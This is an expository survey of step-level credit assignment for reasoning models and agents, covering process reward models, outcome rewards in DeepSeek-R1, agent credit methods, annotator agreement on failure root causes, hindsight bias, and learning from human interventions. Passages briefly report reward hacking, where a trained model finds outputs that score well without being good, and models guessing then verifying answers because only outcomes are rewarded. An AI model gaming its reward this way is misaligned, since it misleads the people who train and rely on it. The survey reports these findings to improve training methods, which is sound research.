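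Running more continuations makes the second step more likely to be labeled correctly, but the first more likely to be mislabeled. This may explain why Wang and colleagues' hard labels for 160 steps from GSM8K agreed with human labels 86 percent of the time with four continuations, but less often with more. Their soft labels came closer to the human ones as the number of continuations grew, though reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

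In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested step labels on 3,400 solutions that people had already checked. They used four completers, which are models that finish a solution from a given step, with eight continuations per step. The labels placed the first error too early mostly on questions the completer could seldom solve. They placed it too late when the completer could repair the mistake, and with a strong completer this happened mostly on questions it usually got right.

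The remedy first measures how often the completer solves the question from scratch. Near the apparent first error, it divides the soft label by that rate and caps the result at 1. If a completer solves a question 40 percent of the time both from scratch and after step 3, the step has done no harm, and its label rises from 0.4 to 1. With this and related changes, a reward model's score for locating errors rose from 19.9 to 59.1 out of 100. The completer had only 1.5 billion parameters, so avoiding much of the noise did not require a stronger labeller.

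### Human and automatic labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team made the most direct comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained reward models on three kinds of step label: labels derived from continuations, labels from a large language model asked to judge each step, and the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each reward model on choosing the best of eight solutions and on finding the first wrong step. The score for the second task combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, and is low if either is low.

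| Step labels from | Solutions | Right answer, best of 8 | Score for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking of the three label types reverses between the two tests. Human labels, with less than a third of the data, produced the best model for finding errors but the worst, by one point, for choosing answers. A simple majority vote scored 66.2 percent at choosing answers, higher than the models trained on any of the three label types.

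Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the tests counting different kinds of mistakes. Best-of-eight selection is scored only on the final answer, so a reward model loses points for rejecting a correct answer reached through bad reasoning. They collected such solutions, and on the 259 from the hardest problem set, a reward model trained on the continuation-based *Math-Shepherd* labels spotted the error in 1.2 percent, while one trained on the human labels in PRM800K spotted it in 28.2 percent. Training on human labels made the reward model better at finding these errors, although it still missed most of them.

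The human labels also covered a different set of solutions from the other labels, so the comparison with them isn't fully controlled. The first two rows use the same solutions, and between those two, the judging model's labels were better for finding errors. Training only on solutions where both methods agreed about the first error used about 40 percent of the data and worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels.

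A larger reward model trained on filtered labels outperformed an outcome reward model of the same size, but the gap depended heavily on the test. It chose a right answer 69.3 percent of the time, against 68.9 percent for the outcome model, but scored 78.3 against 38.9 for finding errors. The difference would therefore matter mainly to someone who wants to know which line to distrust.

A weakness of human labels is that they describe the mistakes of whichever model wrote the solutions. Wang and colleagues found that their automatic labels beat PRM800K at choosing among MATH solutions by LLaMA models. They attribute this partly to having four times as much data and partly to PRM800K covering solutions by a GPT-4 model, which makes different mistakes. Automatic labels are practical to regenerate for each new model, although running eight continuations for each step of a ten-step solution takes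 80 extra runs.

### Why DeepSeek used answer checks

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mostly without reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, whose only rewards were for a right answer and for the required format. For each question, the model writes 16 solutions, and each gets a score relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

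Here r_i is the reward of solution i, and std is the standard deviation. If four of the 16 solutions are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, every word of a right solution scores +1.73 and every word of a wrong one scores −0.58. This is a very crude way to assign credit, yet accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and dropped them for several reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Process reward models also invite *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good, and they need repeated retraining to stay up to date.

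The first two reasons are specific to step labels. The other two apply to any learned reward, and *DeepSeek-R1* rejects outcome reward models for reasoning on the same grounds. So DeepSeek was largely choosing between a learned judge and a fixed check, and it used outcomes because a fixed check could cover them. This is consistent with the success of Lightman and colleagues, whose reward model only chose among finished solutions and so faced only the mistakes already in them. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps changing in whatever direction raises the score, including towards mistakes the reward model fails to detect.

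Adding up step scores rewards padding. If every acceptable step scores 0.9, a ten-step solution gets twice the total of a five-step one. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a fix that rewards the change in score from one step to the next and limits the size of that reward. Without the limit, the changes would add up to the final score minus the starting score, as in potential-based shaping, and filler steps would add nothing.

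The answer check also had drawbacks. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward did not discourage either problem. A later reward for keeping to one language made the text more readable but the results slightly worse.

### Step credit for agents in 2026

Answer checks have since become the usual reward for mathematics and code, in an approach called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The reward still doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that guess an answer to a science problem and verify it instead of deriving it, and conjectures that such training encourages this because a correct answer earns the same reward either way.

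Long agent tasks have renewed interest in step-level credit, since an agent may take 50 actions before it learns whether it succeeded. But people seldom assign that credit. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the correctness of a single agent action is rarely clear-cut, so process reward models for agents estimate it from final outcomes. Continuations are also harder to run for agents than for mathematics, since a live booking site can't be reset to step 3 to sample eight different continuations.

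*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to each step using the environment's replies. Its method, EFCA, scores an action +1 if the reply shows that something changed, such as "You open the drawer", and −1 for a reply such as "Nothing happens". It adds a penalty when the last several actions have all achieved nothing. The resulting score adjusts how much the final reward counts for each step. With an adjustment of 20 percent, opening the drawer in a successful run would count 1.2 times as much as usual, and an action that changed nothing would count 0.8 times as much.

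They report success rates for two small open models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on two tests. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site with over a million products.

| Method | Source of credit | ALFWorld, 1.5B / 7B | WebShop, 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One score for the whole run | 77.9% / 83.3% | 71.4% / 75.0% |
| PPO | Learned estimate of how well the run is going | 54.4% / 80.4% | 51.5% / 68.7% |
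| GiGPO | Outcomes, comparing actions in similar situations | 90.9% / 94.3% | 73.8% / 78.4% |
| EFCA | Outcomes and the environment's replies | 95.3% / 96.0% | 75.9% / 78.9% |

Replacing the single score in GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, with step credit raised success in ALFWorld by 11 to 17 points. In WebShop the gains were 2 to 5 points, and results varied by 2 or 3 points between repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be chance. Huo and colleagues also took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them. PPO also assigns finer credit than GRPO but did worse throughout, so finer credit helps only if it is accurate enough.

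All of this credit comes from outcomes and automatic replies, and the tests count only whether the agent succeeded. They don't measure the share of successes that rest on a bad step, as Uesato and colleagues did. The environment's replies would not supply that measure either. A booking site confirms refundable and non-refundable tickets alike, so a rule that rewards visible progress would mark the worst step of run A as good.

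## How reliably can people say which step went wrong?

If an agent buys the wrong kind of ticket, the booking site's replies can't show the mistake, so a person has to point it out. That is easy in a six-step run, but in runs of more than a hundred steps, people who read the same failed run often blame different steps. They agree much more on narrower questions, such as whether a step completed a listed subgoal.

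### Finding the root cause of a long failure

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs from software repair, terminal work, travel planning, customer service and web browsing. The runs average 156 steps, and many come from teams of agents with separate roles, such as planner and checker. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science annotated them. For each run, a student read the task, the full log and the automatic evaluator's result, then named the responsible role and the root-cause step and gave reasons from the log. Annotating a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

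The *root-cause step* is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is relevant to the failure and still uncorrected when the run ends. If a planner gives a wrong instruction and another agent follows it, the root cause is the planner's instruction. If a checker later overlooks an error, the root cause is still the step that introduced it.

At least two people annotated 294 of the runs, which gives 310 pairs of independent answers.

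| Distance between the two chosen steps | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 10.0% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 11.6% |
| More than 20 steps | 38.1% |

Annotators who disagreed had often picked different errors. Only 31 of the 185 disagreements were within five steps, and most of the gaps would have been small if annotators had usually found the same error and differed only over where it began. In a third of the pairs, they also blamed different roles, and the median gap in those pairs was 42 steps.

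Two experts settled the disagreements, and a final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the cause stayed ambiguous or the label was invalid or poorly supported. The published labels are therefore probably better than one person's answer, but the 40 percent figure is more relevant to anyone who plans to use one annotator per run.

A rough calculation shows how much information such a label carries. Suppose each run has one true root cause, two annotators find it independently with probability q, and they rarely make the same mistake. They then agree in about q² of cases, so 40.3 percent agreement means that each is right about 63 percent of the time. A perfect label on a 156-step run could carry up to log₂ 156 ≈ 7.3 bits. If annotators choose at random when they miss the true step, their labels carry about 3.7 bits, which is still far more than the verdict "failed" carries. The weak point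 of the calculation is the assumption that each run has one true root cause.

### One wrong price, several suspects

One of the travel-planning runs shows why. A user asks for a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for at most $1,200. At step 72, a search returns lodging prices without stating whether they are per night or for the whole stay. In steps 73 to 77, the lodging agent records five candidates and treats each price as the total for two nights, starting with a $483 apartment at step 73 and a $317 apartment at step 74. The agent recommends the $317 apartment at step 83, and at step 86 the planner allocates the rest of the budget to food and activities. A checking agent approves the budget and later rechecks the lodging without noticing the error. Near the end, a manager agent corrects a separate mistake in the food budget but doesn't change the lodging price.

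The prices were per night. Two nights cost $634, which together with $596 for flights makes $1,230 before the traveller has eaten anything.

The official root cause is step 73, where the misreading first appears. But the agent didn't choose the apartment in step 73, and the log doesn't show that step 74 depended on it. A careful reader could pick step 74, where the price that broke the budget enters the plan, or step 83, where the agent commits to it. The automatic evaluator had not tested the budget, but it failed the plan on other grounds, which it classed as common sense. An annotator who started from that result might therefore have looked for a different error.

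### Narrower questions

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge individual steps taken by agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent has to complete in order. For each step, annotators said which subgoal it targeted and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also said whether the step made progress on the subgoal and whether the step completed it. This produced 67,264 labels. A reviewer labelled the same runs before seeing the annotators' answers, which gave the researchers two independent sets to compare.

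They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two people each mark two of 100 steps as wrong, and only one step is marked by both. They agree on 98 steps, but they would agree on about 96 by chance, so kappa is only 0.49. In *AgentLens* (2026), annotators sorted 200 moments in coding runs by purpose, and the rarest category had the lowest kappa, 0.71, despite more than 99 percent raw agreement.

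| Question about a step in OSWorld-Pro | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 0.987 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |
| Does it make progress on the subgoal? | 0.869 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 0.847 |

The two lower figures are for the questions that require more interpretation. For example, a menu option can seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. If a step adds a function that the program needs but also introduces a bug, an annotator could justify saying either that the step made progress or that it didn't.

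Reaching this agreement took annotators 5 to 20 hours per task, roughly 8 to 40 times as long as the students spent on a run in *LongRCA Bench*. The whole project took more than 5,000 hours.

People agree more often when they only judge whether a run succeeded or failed. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two to four graduate students judged each of 931 runs by agents that operate a phone. Any two of them agreed 88.4 percent of the time on average. About half the runs succeeded, so chance agreement would be about 50 percent, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.77. Correcting for chance makes little difference for root causes, because two people who pick steps at random from a 156-step run almost never agree. The 40.3 percent agreement on root causes therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4.

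These figures are hard to compare even on one scale. The *OSWorld-Pro* annotators had at least six months of experience with similar work and had passed tests, and the project had removed tasks with unclear goals. The fixed order of the subgoals also makes agreement easier, because if one step targets subgoal 4, the next usually does too, and kappa doesn't correct for that predictability.

Run length probably also accounts for part of the difference. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.73 for the position of the first mistake, in three groups of runs that averaged 10, 28 and 33 steps. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement among three annotators of multi-agent runs, measured before they discussed their answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, was 0.64 for the step and 0.72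 for the responsible agent. But the annotators in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) marked 15 to 30 percent of their labels as uncertain.

A cleaner comparison would ask the same people two kinds of question about the same material. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) comes close, with a small study of agents that had received a false value from a tool. Two annotators agreed on which value the agent used next in 32 of 35 events. They agreed on whether the agent had made a "quiet replacement" of the false value in only 24 of 42, a kappa of 0.17. Annotators can read the value off the log, but they have to interpret the agent's behaviour to decide whether it was a quiet replacement.

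The same difference probably explains much of the gap between judging subgoals and judging root causes. To judge whether a step completed a subgoal, a person needs the subgoal and the screen before and after the step. To judge which step caused a failure, they need a view of how the task should have been done, and they have to imagine how the run would have continued if the agent had acted differently.

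*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) let three experts mark any number of steps as causing a failure. The experts had passed interviews and a test of their work, yet they disagreed about the failure-causing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code, so the two see the failure begin at different steps. The paper treats such answers as different valid perspectives and keeps them all, along with the experts' reasons.

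Subgoal labels avoid this problem because someone decides in advance what matters. But if the subgoal is "buy a ticket to Chicago", the non-refundable ticket completes it, and annotators could agree perfectly while missing the worst mistake in the run. To catch that mistake, whoever writes the subgoals has to anticipate that refundability matters.

### What "the step that went wrong" can mean

Some disagreements about which step went wrong come from the definition. In run C of the business trip, each of the first four steps has an error cost of 2, for a total of 8. Suppose the traveller accepts any trip with a total of 3 or less.

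- The *earliest decisive error* is step 1. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have led to success, with earlier steps unchanged and everything afterwards going well. Steps 1 and 2 both qualify, and step 1 comes first.
- The *point of no return* is step 2. After step 1 the total is 2 and the trip can still succeed, but after step 2 it is 4.
- The *first visible sign* may come only at step 6, when the traveller reads the itinerary.

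An annotator who imagines correcting one step and leaving the other errors in place would find no decisive error, because the total would fall only to 6.

In mathematics, these definitions often give similar answers, since an uncorrected error in one line usually spoils the result. But agents can continue long after a mistake and sometimes repair it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked all three points in 1,184 failed runs by terminal-based coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, was past recovery by about step 12, and showed a visible sign of failure by about step 16.

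In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to change into the repository's folder, but the command failed without any message. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it built the whole site there. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. Someone who looks for the first visible sign would mark step 23, which is 21 steps after the mistake.

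Even the point of no return is partly a matter of judgement. Zhao and colleagues define it as the point after which they saw no successful recovery, though recovery may still have been possible. In the website run, the agent could probably have moved the finished files into the repository even after step 23. Their two annotators agreed well, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both worked from the same draft labels generated by a language model, which may have made their answers more similar.

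It is also possible to measure where a run was lost. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted coding agents from intermediate points of their own failed runs and counted how often they then succeeded. This is the method that produced soft labels for mathematical steps, applied to agents whose environment can be rebuilt exactly. The loss at step t is

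$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

where V(h_t) is the agent's chance of success if it continues from its history up to step t. The *decisive step* is the one with the largest loss. Locating it took 331 restarts per run on average.

One person with a software-engineering background read 30 failed and 10 successful runs without knowing which were which, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. They wrongly flagged only one successful run but found no mistake in seven of the failed ones. Of the 23 steps they marked in the other failed runs, two were where the agent's chance of success dropped most, three came before that point and 18 came after it. Shen and colleagues also measured the agent's chance of success before and after ten labelled steps, and found no drop at five of them.

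This evidence comes from one annotator and a handful of steps, and the loss measured at a step is not the same as whether the step was a mistake. Suppose a booking agent always buys the cheapest ticket, whatever the traveller wants. If she needs a refundable one, the agent's chance of success is zero from the start, so the purchase causes no measured loss. A person would still be right to mark it as a mistake. Measured losses show where a run departed from the agent's usual performance, which helps in deciding when to restart it. They don't reveal mistakes the agent always makes, so someone has to recognise those before the agent can be trained out of them.

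### How the ending changes the verdict

The *LongRCA Bench* annotators knew that every run had failed, which helped them look for an explanation but could also have distorted how they judged each step. Unlike the peak–end rule, which concerns how people sum up a whole episode, the two biases here can affect the judgement of a single decision.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation. His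 doctor decides to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average if the man survived and −0.05 if he died.

Each student rated both versions, separated by other cases. Across seven such pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understates the bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and again found the bias. In other experiments by Baron and Hershey, people who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

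Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz gave officers in the Israel Defense Forces four versions of one military case, in which a commander either obeyed or disobeyed orders and either succeeded or failed. The officers considered the commander's decisions more justified when the commander succeeded.

An annotator with the same bias would be too lenient with the agent that skipped the visa check without consequence, and too harsh with one that took a sensible risk and was unlucky. Even without this bias, a run's outcome is a poor guide to whether its individual steps were correct. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9 percent of the successful runs contained errors, and Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful coding runs had recovered from at least one error.

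*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes six experiments in which students read a passage of about 150 words on a historical event or a therapy patient, then estimated how likely each of four possible outcomes had been, given the passage. Some students also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. For a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, students who did not read an outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57 percent. Across all 24 comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

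The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered important. On a seven-point scale, they rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 if they had read that the British won and 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. An annotator who knows how a run failed might similarly give more weight to steps that fit that outcome.

The evidence for this experiment is weaker than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

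A similar distortion appears when the judge is a language model. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the model and its instructions the same and changed only whether it could see what happened after the step under review. When it could, it placed the blame later in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was about half the length of the run. It also favoured steps that touched the files the agent was meant to find. Nobody appears to have run the same test with people who label agent runs.

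### Labelling steps before the ending is known

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people label each step before they see what follows. Telling them to ignore the ending is easier, but it may not be enough. Fischhoff asked another group of students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known without it. Rahman and colleagues use a rule of this kind, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. Their annotators agreed fairly well, but that doesn't show whether the rule removed the bias, because people with the same bias would also agree.

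Annotators who can't see how a run ends can miss errors that become visible only later. At step 2 of the website run, an annotator would see a command that printed nothing. A successful change of folder also prints nothing, so most people would probably mark the step as correct. At step 73 of the Fort Lauderdale run, an annotator would see a price with no unit and would have to know the pricing rule to mark the step as wrong.

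Zhao and colleagues measured how much a judge misses this way, though again with a language model. They gave the model only the beginning of a run and had it predict whether the run was already past recovery. Its predictions that a run was lost were right 82 percent of the time. But it detected only 18 percent of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 29 percent when also given the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, adding the requirements raised detection from 3 to 22 percent. Human annotators should probably have the full requirements too, whether or not they can see the ending.

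Outcomes can also give an annotator legitimate information. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn from it about the odds in similar cases. An annotator who doesn't know how often travellers need a visa can learn about the risk from a traveller who was turned back at the border.

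An annotation project could get some of both benefits by asking two questions in sequence. Annotators would first read the run step by step, knowing the requirements but not the ending, and record whether each action was reasonable given what the agent knew. They would then see the rest and record which steps contributed to the result, without changing their earlier answers. The website agent's folder change might be labeled "reasonable" in the first pass and "caused the failure" in the second. From both labels together, a trainer could infer that the agent needs to check where it is before it starts work, which neither label shows alone. The second pass would add to the cost, and annotators' answers to it would still vary.

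## What do interventions and corrections reveal that ratings do not?

People who label a finished run can be swayed by how it ended. Someone who watches an agent work and can take over doesn't know the ending yet, and can also show the agent what to do instead. But interventions are harder to interpret than labels, because one interruption contains several pieces of evidence and most of the time the person does nothing.

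Suppose the traveller in run A of the business trip watches the agent search for flights, stops it just before it buys the non-refundable ticket, and picks a refundable one. The agent then finishes the trip. A learner can use three things she did:

| What the traveller did | What a learner can take from it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Let the flight search pass | The search was acceptable | She was watching and would have objected |
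| Stopped the agent before the purchase | The run was getting worse at that point | She reacted at once |
| Picked a refundable ticket | This ticket is one to copy, or at least better than the other | She chose with care |

A rating of the finished trip would contain none of this. The trip now has no errors, so a high rating would credit the agent with a purchase the traveller made. But the intervention doesn't show how much harm the wrong ticket would have done, because no one bought it.

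### Copying the correction

The simplest use of a correction is to imitate it. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person's actions, but demonstrations cover only the situations the person encounters. An agent that makes a small mistake ends up in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε in familiar situations and each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, the expected total loss over H steps can grow as εH².

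In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on a person's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

The policy's training data now includes examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If recovery is easy, the total loss grows only as εH, where ε is the error rate and H is the number of steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the loss is about 1, compared with a worst case of 100 for plain imitation.

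DAgger requires a person to label every recorded step with the action they would take, but without being in control, which is awkward in a task like driving. In human-gated DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019), the person watches and takes control when the agent seems to be heading for trouble. Only the actions the person takes while in control become new examples. This requires far fewer labels, but the policy gets no examples from the steps the person let pass.

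Intervention data overrepresents situations close to failure. A driver who takes over only when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane produces many examples of steering back and few of ordinary driving. Keeping the original demonstrations in the training data partly offsets this.

Imitation also treats a correction as the right answer when it may be merely acceptable. A traveller overriding an agent in a hurry might take the first refundable ticket she sees, for $600, when the next page has one for $450. A policy that copies her learns to buy the $600 ticket. It is safer to treat her correction as a comparison, which shows only that her ticket was better than the one the agent was about to buy.

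Some interventions include no correction. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a supervisor only blocks catastrophic actions. The blocked actions train a classifier that later blocks similar ones by itself. The agent learns what not to do, but must find a good alternative by trial and error.

### Learning from both acting and not acting

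Jonathan Spencer and colleagues developed a method that also uses the steps where a person doesn't intervene. It treats the moment of intervention as the limit of what the person will tolerate. The method places three constraints on one scoring function: the robot's earlier actions must score on the acceptable side of a threshold, its actions just before the takeover must score on the unacceptable side, and the person's own actions must score better than the alternatives.

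MILE, short for "model-based intervention learning", adds the person's expectations. Yigit Korkmaz and Erdem Bıyık, who published it in 2025, assume that a person has a preferred way of doing the task and a mental model of what the robot will do next. The person becomes likely to step in when the preferred behaviour looks better than the expected behaviour by more than some threshold c, which covers the bother of intervening:

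$$P(\text{step in}) = \Phi\left(\frac{V_{\text{preferred}} - V_{\text{expected}} - c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one, and σ sets how erratic the person is. If c is 1 and σ is 0.5, the person almost always stops an error with a harm of 3, but stops one with a harm of 0.5 only 16 percent of the time. In this model, silence means that the person probably expected too little harm to step in. It can also mean that the person wrongly predicted what the agent would do. A traveller who believes the agent will ask before paying has no reason to stop it on the payment page.

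### 876 corrections of a robot arm

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, by Anjiabei Wang and Tesca Fitzgerald, has the fullest comparison of what the timing and the content of a correction reveal. Wang and Fitzgerald reused data from an experiment in which 120 people each supervised a robot arm for an hour as it put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour. The supervisors could grab the arm and move it at any time.

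In the experiment reported in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), participants thought that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn a bonus for each success. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, some of which led to the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and everyone received the full bonus. The experiment recorded 3,585 corrections, but people often waited until the very end to step in. The researchers kept only the 876 corrections made in the first 90 percent of the planned motion, so that there was enough behaviour before and after each correction to compare.

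Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into comparisons in four ways, two based on what happened after the intervention and two on what happened before it:

- *Whole continuation:* the person's corrected motion, taken as a whole, is better than the rest of the motion the robot had planned.
- *Point by point:* the two motions are each divided into 30 points, and each point of the corrected motion is better than the matching point of the planned one.
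- *Steady decline:* each moment before the intervention is better than the next.
- *Peak and drop:* the motion gets better up to some unobserved peak, then worse until the person steps in.

For each set of comparisons, they trained a model to give every state of the robot a value, then tested the values on corrections held back from training. In the first test, the model inferred where the person wanted the block to go, and was scored by KL divergence, which measures how far its guesses were from the right distribution (0 is perfect). In the second test, another model used the recent values to predict how many seconds later the person would step in.

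| Comparisons | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole continuation | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The first two rows use the same corrections and took the same human effort, but the point-by-point comparisons gave a far smaller error in inferring the goal. Aggregation loss therefore occurs even within a single correction. However, the extra detail comes from assuming that each point in the corrected trajectory is better than its counterpart in the original. If the traveller changes only the ticket and the agent then books the same hotel as before, a point-by-point method would still count the second hotel booking as better than the first.

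The person's correction was most useful for inferring the goal, and the timing of the intervention was most useful for forecasting. But the steady-decline comparisons came second at inferring the goal, even though they did not use the corrected motion. A model that combined steady decline with point-by-point comparisons had the lowest error for the goal, but it was not significantly better than either part alone. Steady decline alone was slightly better at forecasting than the combined model, but that difference was not significant either. The main benefit of combining them is that one model does well on both tests.

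Wang and Fitzgerald also shuffled the order of the values before forecasting. This raised the error for every model except the point-by-point one, so the forecasts depended on how the values changed over time. Most models did about equally well on people whose corrections they had not trained on. An adaptation of MILE did significantly worse than the combined model on both tests. This is weak evidence about the original MILE, because the adaptation learns values instead of a policy.

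There are three reasons for caution. The models also trained on the true goal positions, so the comparisons were not their only source of information. Every motion in the forecasting test ended in a correction, so the test measured whether the model could predict when a person would step in, but not whether they would step in at all. Nobody used the learned values to train a robot, so it is unknown whether they would improve its behaviour.

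In the earlier analysis by Wang and colleagues, adding the time of an intervention improved a robot's estimate of the goal when the robot had data only on where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed. But with last-moment corrections included, adding the time made the estimate worse. Once the person had let go, the time did not help, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal. Timing would probably matter more in tasks where the correction leaves the goal unclear.

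According to Wang and colleagues, the original experiment, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), found that people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot appeared more competent. A learner that treats every intervention as proof of a bad step would penalise good behaviour.

### Feedback that arrives late

People need time to notice a problem and react. If a supervisor stops a robot 0.7 seconds after a mistake and the system records ten states a second, the intervention comes seven states late. A method that treats everything before an intervention as acceptable may therefore label the mistake as acceptable too. The delay can be much longer with software agents. If a supervisor had waited for the first error message from the coding agent that built its website in the wrong folder, they would have silently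 approved 21 steps of misplaced work.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, deals with short delays by spreading feedback over several recent steps. A trainer watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad. The share of the feedback that goes to step k is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step:

$$c_k = \int_{t - e_k}^{t - b_k} f(d)\, \mathrm{d}d$$

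Here t is the time of the button press, b_k and e_k are the start and end times of step k, and f is the probability density of the reaction delay d. Suppose an agent acts every quarter of a second and all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely. When the trainer presses "bad", the latest action gets 8 percent of the blame, the two before it get 42 percent each, and the one before those gets 8 percent. The model of the trainer's judgement is then trained so that the weighted sum of its predictions for those steps matches the button press.

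Spreading the blame for a press across several steps avoids putting it all on the wrong one, but it also puts some on steps that didn't cause the press. Over many presses, the steps that did cause them should become distinguishable from the rest. The correction works only if the assumed delays are about right, and it can't help with a mistake that stays invisible for 21 steps.

Brain activity may provide a faster signal than a button press. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews its use as feedback. When people see an error, an electrode cap can detect a characteristic response within about half a second, before many of them would have pressed a button.

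Another problem with live feedback is that people's standards change as they watch. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined scores from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three video games. Each person gave live scores on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, for 5 minutes in a bowling game and 10 minutes in each of two searching games. Ji and Chen suspected that people praise an agent for exploring at first, then mark down the same behaviour once they expect the agent to head for the goal.

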